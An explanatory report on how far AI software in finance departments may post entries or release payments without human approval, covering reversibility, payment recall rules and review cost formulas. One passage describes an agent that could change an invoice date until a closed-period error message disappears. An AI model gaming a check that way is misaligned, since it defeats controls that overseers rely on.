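# When AI Can Act Without Human Approval in Financial Operations

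## How AI output takes effect in a finance department

Finance departments use AI systems to read supplier invoices, assign transactions to accounts, draft accounting entries, assemble payments and compare the company's books with its bank statements. Clerks used to do most of this by hand, and a second person checked the result. Software can now do much of the clerks' work, and companies have to decide how much of the checking to keep.

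An AI output takes effect when it changes the company's official records or moves its money. Until then it is a proposal, and a wrong proposal wastes little more than the time it takes to discard. Under auto-commit, an output takes effect without a person reviewing that item first, while human approval requires a named person to accept the item first. A company chooses between the two separately for each step of its work. For example, it can let software code card purchases without review and still require two signatures on every bank transfer.

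### One invoice from receipt to reconciliation

Suppose a wholesaler orders 400 shipping cartons at $12 each. Its buyers issue a purchase order, which records what the company agreed to buy and at what price. When the cartons arrive, the warehouse enters a delivery record. The supplier then emails a PDF invoice for $4,800.

Extraction turns that PDF into data fields for the supplier, invoice number, date, line items, tax and total. Coupa, which sells purchasing and payment software, claims over 96% accuracy for its invoice processing. Lombardo (2026), who cites the figure in *The Agentic Enterprise Is Here*, doesn't specify whether it counts fields or whole invoices. If software reads each field correctly 96% of the time, and errors are independent, only about two in three ten-field invoices will be entirely correct.

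Extracting data from an invoice does not change the company's official records. The software must then match the invoice to an entry in the vendor master, the company's file of suppliers and their bank accounts, and an error at this step can do real damage. If no supplier fits, an AI agent (software in which a model chooses and carries out a series of steps) may create a new record, and later payments will go to whatever bank account that record holds. Microsoft offers a Payables Agent for Business Central, its accounting system for smaller companies. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, the agent blocks every supplier record it creates, and no invoice from that supplier can proceed until a person lifts the block. Companies usually phone the supplier's finance department before lifting it.

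Coding assigns each invoice line to an account in the general ledger, the company's central record of account balances. The cartons belong under packaging expense. If a model codes them as office supplies instead, profit is still correct and only the breakdown of costs is wrong. If it records them as stock for resale, this month's expenses leave out the cost, and reported profit is $4,800 too high.

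Matching compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, which accountants call a three-way match. Here all three agree on 400 cartons, and the invoice and purchase order agree on a price of $12. If the warehouse had received only 380 cartons, the invoice would become an exception, and someone would have to decide whether to pay the lower amount or wait for the rest. A match doesn't change the ledger, but in many companies it serves as an approval, because a matched invoice moves on towards payment without further review. A system that pairs an invoice with the wrong purchase order has then, in effect, approved the bill.

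Posting records the entry in the general ledger. Each entry has two equal sides, here a debit of $4,800 to packaging expense and a credit of $4,800 to accounts payable, the account that shows what the company owes its suppliers. The amount then flows into management reports, tax returns and eventually the published accounts. Some entries have no invoice. At month-end, accountants write journal entries directly, for example to record electricity the company has used but not yet been billed for. AI systems now draft these entries as well.

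Before the due date, the invoice joins a payment batch, a list of amounts and bank accounts that goes to the company's bank. No money moves until the batch is released. Finance departments have long divided this work so that no one person can request, approve and execute the same transaction, a practice called segregation of duties. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break*, an October 2026 article in the payments trade press, describes finance chiefs applying the same division to AI agents by keeping the approval step outside the agent's control. Once the payment goes out, a second ledger entry reduces both accounts payable and cash by $4,800.

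The withdrawal appears on the bank statement some days later. In bank reconciliation, the company matches each statement line with a ledger entry and investigates anything left unmatched. The cartons already have an entry, so matching only marks it as cleared. A card purchase or bank fee often has no entry yet, and small-business software chooses an account for the line and posts the entry in one step. "Auto-reconciled" can therefore mean that software has created a new ledger entry based on its own estimate of the right account. Reconciliation is also where a company discovers duplicate payments and other mistakes from earlier steps, so a careless match can hide an error that a person would have found.

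### Fixed rules and probabilistic models

Accounting software posted entries without review long before it used language models. A typical bank rule codes every payment to the telephone company as telephone expense. A person writes the rule, colleagues can read it, and it treats the same input the same way until someone edits it. The rule can still miscode a payment, since the telephone company may also sell handsets, but its author can predict which transactions it will get wrong.

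A machine-learning model estimates from past transactions which account or match is most likely, and usually attaches a confidence score. It has no explicit condition that a person can read. Its accuracy is measured as the share of similar items it gets right, and the confidence score does not show whether a particular item is one of the failures. Results can also change when the vendor updates the model or when the model learns from users' corrections, and a language model can give different answers to the same question.

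Most products combine fixed rules with AI models. Workday's *Concept* page on AI bank reconciliation says that fixed matching rules run first and a model then works on whatever they left unmatched. Microsoft's agent looks for a supplier by exact registration number, then by similar name and address, and finally through an AI search of past transactions. Xero's *The first pass, done. The final say, yours*, a product page for small-business accounting software, lists four methods, and the software shows the user which one produced each result. "Rule" applies a bank rule the user set up, and "match" ties the bank line to a document already in the books. "Memory" follows how the same business treated similar transactions before. "Prediction" relies on how other Xero customers treated them. Those customers may keep their books differently, so a reviewer with limited time would do well to check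 the predictions first.

Agents differ from fixed rules even more than other models do, because an agent's model chooses the steps as well as the answer. The Payables Agent works through Business Central's screens much as an employee would, and Microsoft notes that it can read an error message, adjust its input and try again. This is useful when the error is a misplaced decimal point, but companies also use error messages to stop people from proceeding. A clerk who learns that an invoice date falls in a closed month may ask about it, whereas software that changes the date until the message disappears could pass the check but defeat its purpose.

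### Four modes of acting

In suggestion-only mode, the software suggests options and a person makes the entry. Workday displays up to three possible matches for a bank line, listed from most to least confident, and the user clicks to accept one. If the user does nothing, the books do not change.

When a person must approve each item, the software finishes the work and the person accepts, changes or rejects it. This job differs from the one in suggestion mode more than the screens indicate. An ITWeb article promoting Braintree, a consultancy that installs Business Central, says that an employee who receives suggestions remains the author, while one who works with an agent judges a completed document. The article warns that this judgment can become a formality. According to Intuit's *Learn about Accounting Agent features*, the company's QuickBooks accounting software groups transactions whose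 suggested coding it rates as very reliable under the label "Ready to post". The user can post the whole group with one click, and so could approve every item without reading any.

Under auto-commit with later sampling, entries post immediately and a person checks some of them afterwards. Errors remain in the books in the meantime, and any report run before the check includes them.

Auto-commit with a delay holds the output for a set time, such as until the bank's 4 p.m. cut-off, and then lets it take effect unless someone cancels it. This may look just like an approval queue on screen, but if the reviewer is off sick, the payment goes through, whereas an approval queue would hold it. A company that relies on the delay has to make sure someone is available to review the output before the delay ends.

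One product can combine several modes. Xero's software reconciles a bank line automatically when confidence is high, and otherwise leaves a suggestion for the user. The confidence threshold is the score above which the software acts automatically, and coverage is the share of items above that threshold.

### Practice in late 2026

The largest payment figures come from Coupa itself. Coupa (2026) announced in August that its Payment Batch Creation Agent "autonomously ran" 14 batches in five weeks, containing 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million, or about $8,400 per payment. CFOtech attributes all the batches to one customer, so they are not evidence of general practice. "Ran" also overstates what the agent does. PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* explains that the agent prepares the batch, and a human or a separate system must approve the release before any money moves.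 The mention of a separate system suggests that a customer could automate the release as well.

Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* says that the agent creates drafts and never posts an invoice without explicit human approval. A person must also approve each new supplier and each conversion of a draft into a purchase invoice. Microsoft's product overview is less strict about the intermediate checks, saying that supervisor review of a draft depends on the settings and the agent's confidence, and that Microsoft intends to make some review steps optional in time. The agent also lacks purchase-order matching and anomaly detection, so the person approving the carton invoice would have to notice the 20 missing cartons unaided.

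Other vendors already let software write to the books unreviewed, and Xero is the clearest case. Xero reported in *What's new in Auto Bank Reconciliation* (August 2026) that the feature had reconciled more than 100 million transactions while still in beta. Customers switch it on one bank account at a time and can reverse any line afterwards. Xero claims that it handles over 60% of the transactions it receives, with about 96% accuracy, and aims for more than 80% coverage. The accuracy figure is less reliable than it looks because Xero counts a line as accurate if no user corrected it, even if the entry is wrong and nobody opened it.

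Intuit is more cautious about what it posts automatically. Its auto-post feature covers paychecks and tax payments made through QuickBooks Payroll and bills that customers paid through QuickBooks Bill Pay. Intuit's own systems handled these payments, so the software is matching a bank line to a transaction it already has on record and has little to estimate. Intuit has promised accountants that its agent will never post anything "without your knowledge", which commits it to notifying them but not to getting their approval.

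Several companies let customers decide what AI can do without approval. Tipalti, a payables software company, markets an agent that covers invoice capture, coding, approvals, payments and reconciliation. Finance teams choose which of these activities it handles independently, and Tipalti expects them to add more as their confidence grows. According to The Paypers' *Ramp, AWS sign deal for AI-enabled finance platform*, Ramp, which provides company cards and finance software, has agents that code expenses and process invoices continuously, and the company says every action can be audited and reversed. For its large-enterprise service, Ramp (2026) promises human review of "high-risk decisions". Oracle (2026) claims that its new finance applications can "make and execute decisions" within business processes. These sales statements show that customers can buy the capability, but not how many have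 switched approval off.

Finance chiefs sound more conservative than the vendors, though they are not all answering the same question. In CFO Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, published in November 2026, only Kenneth Paqvalén of Aptitude Software spoke directly about journals. He would want a person to approve AI-prepared entries before he considered anything more autonomous. Irina Berkon of the blockchain company Metallicus, who discussed payments, would let an agent prepare or initiate a request, but that alone would not give it authority to approve and execute the request. For large or unusual payments, she wants human approval or several independent authorizations to stay mandatory. She added that a second AI agent is not an independent check if it shares the first one's permissions or weaknesses. Dean Quiambao, a partner at the accounting firm Armanino, wants different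 employees to configure an agent and approve its results.

Jake Shuster of Garner Health described the most extensive use of AI. His company has nearly 750 employees and four accountants, and he said that Anthropic's Claude generates everything from bank reconciliations to the monthly close, the process of completing a month's accounts. Shuster stressed that his staff must know what good work looks like, but he did not describe which outputs a person approves before they post. Four interviews are too few to show what finance departments do in general, but they show that a company can hand most of the preparation to AI while the question of approval remains open.

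Payments executives described a similar arrangement in PYMNTS's October 2026 series *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval*. They expect software to handle routine approvals and employees to handle exceptions, with the company answerable for both. All four work for firms that sell payment technology or services.

Spending data offer a rough check on claims that AI is working autonomously. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that business use of AI, measured by the amount of text AI providers process, holds steady through the working week and drops sharply at weekends, just as company card spending does. Agents working around the clock should make the weekend drop smaller. However, the finding covers all business use, and the weekend drop is a poor test of autonomy in finance. An agent that posts invoices without review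 as they arrive would also do little on Saturdays, because few suppliers send invoices then.

### The example company

The wholesaler that bought the cartons is an invented company, and this example assumes it has 10,000 bank and card transactions a month. AI software codes all of them and puts 3%, or 300 a month, in the wrong account. An employee takes two minutes to review a transaction, which costs $1.50 at $45 an hour.

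The 3% figure is an assumption, not a vendor's result. It is close to the roughly 4% of auto-reconciled lines that Xero's users correct, but Xero's figure covers only lines the software matched with high confidence. A company that let software code everything could well have a higher error rate. Reviewing every transaction would take the wholesaler about 333 hours a month, roughly the work of two full-time employees, and cost $15,000.

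## Sorting actions by whether a mistake can be undone

One misread invoice can lead a wholesaler to record a cost in the wrong account and pay the wrong company. The wholesaler can move the cost in a minute, but it may never get the money back. Reversibility means how completely, how cheaply and for how long a company can undo the effects of a mistaken action. It is a good starting point for deciding what AI may do without approval, because a company can assess reversibility before it knows how accurate a model is.

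### Three meanings of "reversible"

Ramp says customers can reverse every action its agents take, but it may mean only that the software has an undo function. A company needs to know whether the system can reverse the action, whether the law and the other party allow it, and whether anyone has relied on the result in the meantime.

Suppose the wholesaler pays its $4,800 carton invoice twice. Accounting software typically lets a user void the second payment, which adds $4,800 back to both cash and accounts payable in the ledger. But the supplier still has the money, and recovering it depends on bank rules or the supplier's goodwill. Voiding the entry can even make the loss harder to see, because the ledger will overstate cash until someone reconciles it with the bank account.

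A wrong entry can cause trouble if people rely on it before it is corrected, even when no outsider has to agree to the correction. The longer the entry stands, the more people are likely to have used it. If AI software records $60,000 of packaging as stock for resale, an accountant can correct the entry without asking anyone. But the wholesaler may already have sent that month's accounts to a lender that requires it to make a minimum profit, and the correct figures may show that it has broken the terms of the loan. Managers may also have paid bonuses on a profit that was $60,000 too high.

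### Seven actions, from easiest to hardest to undo

The ranking below follows ordinary accounting practice. Details vary by country and with each company's own policies.

| Action | How the company undoes it | Time limit | Who must consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft coding | Change or discard the draft | Until posting | Nobody |
| Posting in an open period | Reverse the entry and post the right one | Until the period closes, often days or weeks after month-end | Nobody outside the finance department |
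| Posting, once the period has closed | Correct it in the current period, or reopen the old one; restate published accounts if the error is large enough to influence readers | None in the ledger itself | Usually the head of accounting, to reopen a period; directors and auditors become involved in a restatement |
| Customer write-off | Put the debt back on the books and resume collection | The legal deadline for suing over the debt | Nobody, if the write-off stayed internal; possibly the customer, if the company said it owed nothing |
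| Filed tax return | File an amended return | Often years; for a US federal income tax refund, generally three years from filing or two from payment, whichever is later | The tax authority, for a refund |
| Change to a supplier's bank details | Restore the old details | The next payment to that supplier | Nobody, for the record; the recipient or its bank, for money already sent |
| Released payment | Ask the bank to reverse or recall it | From five banking days to 13 months, depending on the method and the error | Often the recipient or its bank |

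Changes to bank details rank near the bottom for reversibility. An employee can restore the correct details in seconds, but every payment made before then goes to the wrong account, which is why fraudsters try to get companies to change them. Undoing the mistake also requires recovering those payments, which may not be possible.

A write-off removes a customer's unpaid bill from the company's assets because the company no longer expects to collect it. The entry alone doesn't cancel the debt, but if the software also emails the customer a statement showing a zero balance, the customer may reasonably believe the company has forgiven it. A company should therefore classify an action together with whatever it triggers automatically. Posting an invoice is easy to undo on its own, but much harder if the invoice joins a payment batch that goes out the same evening.

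PYMNTS sees the biggest opportunity for mid-sized companies in automating payment investigations, reconciliation and approvals before letting agents move money. Investigations are a sensible early choice because they mostly produce information. Approvals are riskier than this advice suggests, because an approved invoice moves on towards payment.

### When a payment becomes final

A payment is final once the payer can no longer take the money back on their own. How soon that happens depends on the payment method, and the rules also vary with the kind of mistake.

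#### US batch payments

The Automated Clearing House (ACH) network moves payments between US banks in batches, under rules written by the industry body Nacha. Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement* lists the errors that justify a reversal: a duplicate payment, the wrong recipient, the wrong amount, the wrong date, and certain payroll credits to departing employees. The reversal must reach the recipient's bank within five banking days after the date the original payment settled between the banks.

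The date rule covers only a payment that went out later than intended or a collection from someone's account that happened too early. If AI software pays an invoice a month early, the wholesaler has no right to reverse the payment on that ground. It also has no right to reverse a correct payment just because the goods were faulty.

A reversal must also be for the same amount as the original payment. Suppose only 380 cartons arrived, so the company meant to pay $4,560, but the wholesaler's software paid the full $4,800. The company can't take back just the extra $240. It has to reverse the whole payment and send a new one for the right amount.

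The recipient doesn't have to agree to a reversal. Stockman Bank's *Reversals*, one bank's terms for its customers, requires notice to the recipient but no authorization. But according to Nacha (2024), the recipient's bank doesn't have to process a reversal and may return it if the account lacks the money. The Clearing House (2021), which operates payment systems for US banks, says the payer may try again, but only within the original five days.

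After the deadline, the payer's bank can still ask the recipient's bank to return the money. Nacha's *ACH Operations Bulletin #1-2024* (2024) set April 2025 as the start of a rule that requires the recipient's bank to report the status of such a request within ten banking days, though it doesn't guarantee a refund.

An AI agent shouldn't have unrestricted use of reversals either. The recipient's bank can return an improper reversal, and Nacha can open enforcement proceedings. A willful or reckless violation that involves at least 500 entries, or several entries totalling at least $500,000, can bring a fine of up to $500,000 per occurrence. Software that reversed large batches to undo any kind of mistake could quickly reach those thresholds.

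#### Wires

Companies generally use wires for large or urgent payments. The main US law on wires is Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states have adopted. A Federal Reserve regulation applies it to Fedwire, the central bank's wire system. Under New York's version, the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025), the sender can cancel without the bank's agreement only if its notice gives the bank a reasonable opportunity to act before accepting the order.

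After a bank accepts a payment order, the sender can cancel it only if the bank agrees or the transfer system's rules allow cancellation without the bank's agreement. If another bank stands between the sender's bank and the recipient's, each has to cancel its own order in turn. Once the recipient's bank has accepted an order, it can be cancelled only if it was unauthorized, was a duplicate, paid someone not entitled to the money, or paid too much. The sender is normally liable for the bank's losses and expenses from the attempt, including legal fees, even if the cancellation fails.

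A badly handled correction can also make an error worse. BankersOnline's *Phil & Kathy's Inc. v. Safra National Bank of New York* describes a faulty $1.5 million wire that the sending bank tried to fix in two ways. Both worked, and the recipient ended up with $3 million. The company that sent the wire sued the recipient's bank for the extra $1.5 million and lost, as it did on appeal. An agent could cause the same kind of double payment if it tries another route whenever its first correction seems to have failed.

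#### Instant payments in the US and the EU

FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, operates around the clock and gives recipients immediate access to their money. Under the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026), the sender's bank can only ask for a payment to be returned, and should do so within 60 calendar days. The recipient's bank can agree, refuse or return part of the money. If it needs to investigate, it has up to ten business days under the guidelines to give a final answer. It can also accept a payment without posting it to the recipient's account while it checks something, but the sender can't control this.

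Euro instant transfers settle within ten seconds, according to ACI Worldwide's *SEPA Instant Payments*. They share their recall rules with ordinary euro transfers, and the European Payments Council's *Clarification Paper on SCT and SCT Inst Scheme Rulebooks* (2025) sets out two procedures:

- In a **recall**, the payer's bank asks for the money back because of a duplicate, a technical problem or fraud. It has ten banking business days for duplicates and technical problems, and 13 months for fraud. The recipient's bank can sometimes agree without asking its customer, if the law or an agreement permits.
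- In a **request for recall by the originator**, the payer asks because it used the wrong account number or amount, or without giving a reason. It can do so for 13 months, but only the recipient can agree.

The recipient's bank has 15 banking business days to answer a request to return an instant transfer, and it must refuse if its customer never replies. Reversing most AI payment errors would probably require the recipient's consent. The European Payments Council's *Guidance On Reason Codes For SCT Inst R-transactions* (2024) classifies the return of a wrong amount as a request by the payer, even when a technical error caused the mistake. It also notes that the 2025 rulebook removed the scheme's maximum amount for an instant transfer. A single mistake can now be much larger unless a bank or the company sets its own limit.

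#### When the recipient has spent the money

None of these systems guarantees repayment once the recipient's account is empty. The recipient's bank can return an ACH reversal unpaid. In the EU, the payer must pursue the recipient directly, outside the recall procedure. Even after a wire is successfully cancelled, the recipient's bank can recover only what the law on mistaken payments allows.

Whether a payment can be recovered can depend as much on who received it as on how it was sent. A regular supplier that is paid $4,800 twice will usually refund the duplicate or deduct it from the next invoice because it wants to keep the customer, an incentive that a stranger lacks. A company could reasonably treat a payment to an established supplier's long-used account as more reversible than a first payment to a new supplier, even when both go by the same method.

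### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Financial Times revealed the mistake the following February, in a report The Irish Times published as *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025). A person made the error by hand, but the case shows why some mistakes can be undone.

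A sanctions filter had stopped four transactions, worth $280 in total, on their way to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. Citi cleared them quickly, but they remained stuck in its system. Its technology team told a payments employee to enter them manually on a rarely used backup screen, where the amount field came pre-filled with 15 zeros that the employee had to delete but didn't. A second official, assigned to check the transaction before processing the next morning, also missed the error. A third employee spotted a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the entry posted, and Citi reversed the entry several hours later.

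Citi could do this because the error lay between two of its own ledger accounts, according to a spokesperson cited in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025). No other bank had to agree, and no money had left the bank. In 2020, by contrast, Citi mistakenly wired about $900 million to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, which led to a two-year legal battle.

The spokesperson added that the bank could never have executed a payment of $81 trillion, and that other controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. The first claim is easy to believe, since the sum was more than one and a half times the combined value of every company in the S&P 500. But that reasoning doesn't apply to smaller errors. If the employee had typed a single extra zero and credited $2,800, Citi could have reversed the entry just as easily, but the error might have gone unnoticed because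 the balances would have looked much less strange. Citi recovered the wrong amounts in ten "near misses" of $1 billion or more in 2024, a count that can't include errors nobody found.

### Reversible errors that nobody notices

An action is not necessarily safe for AI to take just because the company can reverse it. The wholesaler's card purchases look ideal for automatic posting because, if software posts them all without review, an accountant can fix each of the roughly 300 monthly errors in about a minute while the period is open.

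But someone has to find the errors first. After a year, the ledger would contain 3,600 wrong entries among 120,000. Fixing them would take about 60 hours, but finding them by reviewing every transaction would cost $180,000 at $1.50 each, the same as reviewing every transaction as it arrived. By then the company might also have used the figures in a tax return or a loan application. A company should therefore record how long each kind of error usually takes to come to light, as well as how easily it can be fixed.

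How long a mistake goes unnoticed depends on whether anyone has a reason to complain. If a payment goes to the wrong account, the real supplier will eventually ask for its money, though perhaps only after the invoice is overdue. A duplicate payment may show up as an unmatched line on the bank statement. Coding packaging as office supplies produces no such signal, because the ledger still balances and no outsider has lost anything. A feature such as Xero's "memory" method could also repeat an uncorrected mistake in later entries.

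A right to reverse a payment is useful only if the company can notice the error and act on it before the deadline. If a company reconciles its bank account only on the last of a month's 21 banking days and needs one day to get an ACH reversal to the recipient's bank, it can reverse only payments that settled in the last five of those days. If duplicate payments are spread evenly over the month, it will find more than three-quarters of them too late. With daily reconciliation, the same company could reverse nearly all of them under the same bank rules, assuming the money was still there.

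A careless match in bank reconciliation is risky for the same reason. An accountant can undo the match in seconds, but if it hid a duplicate payment, the deadline for recovering the money may have passed by the time anyone notices.

### Holding periods and staged release

A company can make an action easier to reverse by adding a holding period during which it can cancel the action without anyone else's consent. For wires, Article 4A gives the sender a right to cancel until the bank accepts the order, but that may leave very little time. Holding a payment inside the company's own system is safer because the bank hasn't received it yet. For instant payments, the company's own system is the only dependable place for a delay.

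The hold has to be long enough for some check to happen. If a nightly program compares new payments with old ones to find duplicates, a payment should wait at least until the program has run and someone has had time to act on the result. A hold with no check only delays the payment. Some checks take too long for a hold to be practical, such as comparing payments with a supplier's monthly statement.

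Holding a payment costs little when the invoice isn't due for weeks. It can cost more if the supplier offers a discount for early payment. A 2% discount on the carton invoice, for example, is worth $96. The wholesaler could avoid most of that cost by starting the hold as soon as it approves the invoice instead of on the day payment is due.

Changes to bank details benefit most from a hold. The company can store the new account number immediately but block payments to it, as Microsoft's agent does with new suppliers, until someone calls the supplier on a number already on file. An employee who finds a mistake during the hold can restore the old details before any money moves.

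Releasing a payment in stages limits how much money is at risk before the company learns whether something is wrong. Busey's *2024 Nacha Operating Rules* (2024), a guide for the bank's corporate customers, describes the prenote, a zero-value ACH entry that tests whether an account number is valid. A valid account can still belong to the wrong person, so a prenote catches typing errors better than it catches misdirected payments. A small first payment that the supplier confirms receiving is stronger evidence that the account is the right one, provided the company gets that confirmation through contact details it already trusts.

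Companies can split large batches in the same way. The 14 batches that Coupa's agent prepared averaged about $1.4 million each. A customer that released a tenth of such a batch first would put roughly $144,000 at risk while it checked the amounts and recipients. This works well when one fault affects the whole file, such as when the software shifts every account number down a row. It is much less useful against a single wrong payment, which has a nine-in-ten chance of being in the unreleased part.

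## Calculating when a review is worth its cost

Reviewing a card purchase costs the wholesaler $1.50 whether or not the software coded it correctly. The software gets 97% of its entries right, so most reviews find nothing to fix, and reviewers also miss some of the errors. Reviewing is worth its cost only if catching the remaining errors saves more than the wholesaler spends on all the reviews, which depends on four numbers.

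### The break-even formula

Let p be the probability that an item is wrong, and L the average loss when a wrong item takes effect. A company that commits the item without review can expect to lose p × L.

Now suppose someone reviews the item first. The review costs c, which covers the reviewer's time and any harm from the delay. The reviewer catches a share d of the wrong items (the reviewer detection rate) and misses the remaining 1 − d. Review is the cheaper choice when its cost, plus the loss from missed errors, comes to less than the loss without review:

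c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L

Moving the missed errors to the right-hand side leaves

p × d × L > c

The left side is the average loss that one review prevents. Dividing both sides by d × L gives the break-even error rate, c / (d × L). A review is worth its cost when the error rate is higher than that.

The detection rate should count only errors that the reviewer goes on to fix. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of mistakes in US food-assistance payments, assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that reviewers correct 80% of the flagged errors. Reviewers therefore fix 64% of the detectable errors, and they also spend time on the corrections that fail.

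### Chow's rule and imperfect reviewers

The formula comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) looked for the best way to design a machine that could reject a character instead of guessing, and assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described an optimal rejection rule, now known as Chow's rule, under which a classifier declines to answer when its best answer is too likely to be wrong. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives the threshold as (cost of rejecting − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer). If correct answers cost nothing, this is c / L.

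Chow's threshold omits d, which amounts to assuming that whoever receives a rejected item always gets it right. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, point out that this older approach does not model how well anyone handles the rejected items. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived a more general rule for two classifiers in sequence, in which the first should pass an item on when the expected drop in errors exceeds the cost of using the second. A human reviewer lowers the chance of error from p to p × (1 − d), a drop of p × d, so the break-even formula is their rule with a person as the second classifier and errors measured in dollars.

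A model's low confidence is a poor reason to refer an item to a person who is no better at judging it. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that referral can be wasteful when the second decision-maker specializes in something else, or when the right answer is unclear. A clerk who knows nothing about import duty will catch almost no errors in customs invoices, so that clerk's review isn't worthwhile at any realistic error rate.

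Manufacturers use a similar rule to decide whether to inspect parts. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) describes the version by the statistician W. Edwards Deming. The factory divides the cost of inspecting one piece by the cost of accepting a defective one. If the share of defective pieces is higher than the result, the factory should inspect every piece. Otherwise, it should inspect none.

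### Coding card purchases

Suppose the wholesaler's reviewers catch 60% of miscoded transactions, and an uncaught error costs $40 on average. Both figures are illustrative, as are the 3% error rate and the $1.50 cost of a review. Most miscoded purchases do no harm or take a minute to fix, but a few lead to a wrong tax deduction or a bad decision, and the $40 average includes them all.

A $1.50 review that catches 60% of errors, each costing $40, breaks even at an error rate of $1.50 / (0.6 × $40), or 6.25%. With a perfect reviewer, as in Chow's rule, the break-even rate would be 3.75%. The software's 3% error rate is below both, so a review would cost more than it saves on average.

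Committing all 10,000 transactions without review produces 300 errors a month, which cost $12,000. Reviewing all of them costs $15,000 in staff time, and the reviewers still miss 120 errors costing $4,800, for a total of $19,800. The company would spend $15,000 to prevent $7,200 of losses.

Even that comparison overstates the value of review, because it assumes that reviewers never make a correct entry wrong. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a closely related rule for software that reads financial documents and recommends measuring how often reviewers make this mistake. If the wholesaler's reviewers wrongly changed 1% of the 9,700 correct entries, they would add 97 errors costing $3,880, more than half of what they save.

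When the average error rate is 3%, some group of transactions can still have a rate well above 6.25%, so many products send only low-confidence items to a person.

### Changing a supplier's bank details

Suppose AI software reads an email from a supplier and updates the bank account on file. Assume that 0.5% of such changes are wrong, either because the software misread a digit or because the email came from a fraudster. An employee who phones the supplier catches 80% of these errors, the call and the wait cost $20, and an uncaught error costs $60,000. These figures are also illustrative.

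Without review, the expected loss is $300 per change. The phone call costs $20 and prevents $240 of that loss, for a net saving of $220. Errors are six times rarer here than in card coding, but each one costs 1,500 times as much, so review is still easily worth its cost. The break-even error rate is about 0.04%, or one change in 2,400.

US fraud statistics suggest that $60,000 is not too high for the fraudulent cases. In business email compromise, criminals impersonate a supplier or a colleague to redirect a payment. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3, 2026) counted 24,768 complaints of it in 2025 and puts the losses at $3 billion, or about $120,000 per complaint. However, a few very large thefts probably raise that average, and companies that lost little may not have complained. CyberScoop reports that most of the fraud was carried out by wire transfer, which is hard to cancel.

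### How wrong the inputs can be

The table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others unchanged, to reverse the decision.

| Input | Card purchase | Review would pay if | Bank-detail change | Review would stop paying if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error probability (p) | 3% | above 6.25% | 0.5% | below 0.04% |
| Detection rate (d) | 60% | impossible: it would have to be 125% | 80% | below 6.7% |
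| Loss per uncaught error (L) | $40 | above $83 | $60,000 | below $5,000 |
| Review cost (c) | $1.50 | below $0.72 | $20 | above $240 |

The decision on bank details would stay the same even if any one estimate were wrong by a factor of ten. The decision on card purchases could change more easily. If one miscoded purchase in 200 led to a $10,000 tax penalty that the company had overlooked, the average loss would rise from $40 to $90, and reviewing every purchase would be worth the cost. The wholesaler should therefore focus on estimating the loss from coding errors rather than refining the figures for bank details.

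It is also unlikely to be able to show that the phone call is unnecessary. To be 95% confident that errors are rarer than one in 2,400, it would need about 7,200 independent changes in a row without a mistake, and few companies change that many suppliers' details in a decade.

Underestimating the error rate does more damage than overestimating it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how people check AI work. In that model, someone who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are can lose almost five times as much as someone who thinks they are ten times more common. Lijo also tested this with an AI reviewer that checked short financial briefs against company filings. When the reviewer believed errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It then let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared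 with none when it knew the true rate. The test covered only one AI model, so it doesn't show how much a human reviewer would cut back.

A single company-wide threshold is also risky because estimated probabilities can be wrong. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when they are, and separate thresholds for different classes can do better. A finance department can apply this by calculating a break-even rate for each type of transaction.

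### Longer reviews and longer queues

More expensive reviews tend to catch a larger share of errors. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) notes that a quick look finds the obvious errors, but finding the rest takes recalculation, outside confirmation or an expert. A company can apply the formula to each additional review step, counting only the errors that earlier steps missed.

For the bank-detail change, the first phone call leaves $60 of expected loss. A second, independent check that also caught 80% would cost $20 and prevent $48 of that loss, so it is worth doing. A third would prevent only $9.60, less than its $20 cost.

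A second check is worth less if it isn't independent of the first. If both employees call the same fraudulent phone number, for example, the second call is worth almost nothing. A second AI model may have a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three leading language models on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, so they tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Forecasting is very different from checking bank details, and some of the answers may have been in the training data. But if a second model caught only 20% of what the first check missed, it would prevent $12 of loss, less than the $20 the check costs.

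A shorter review of card purchases still costs more than it saves. In Lijo's model, each further minute of checking finds the same fraction of the remaining errors, so if two minutes catch 60% of errors, one minute catches about 37%. The wholesaler would then spend 75 cents to prevent 44 cents of loss.

Delay can cost more than the reviewer's time. The carton invoice offered a $96 discount for early payment. If waiting for review creates a 5% chance of missing that discount, the delay adds an expected $4.80 to the review's $1.50 cost.

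Each review also delays the transactions waiting behind it. If the wholesaler had two employees review every transaction, and each worked 173 hours a month, they would be busy about 96% of the time. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a standard formula in which the average wait is proportional to u / (1 − u), where u is the share of time that reviewers are busy. That ratio is 4 at 80% and 24 at 96%, so the average wait would be six times as long at 96% as at 80%.

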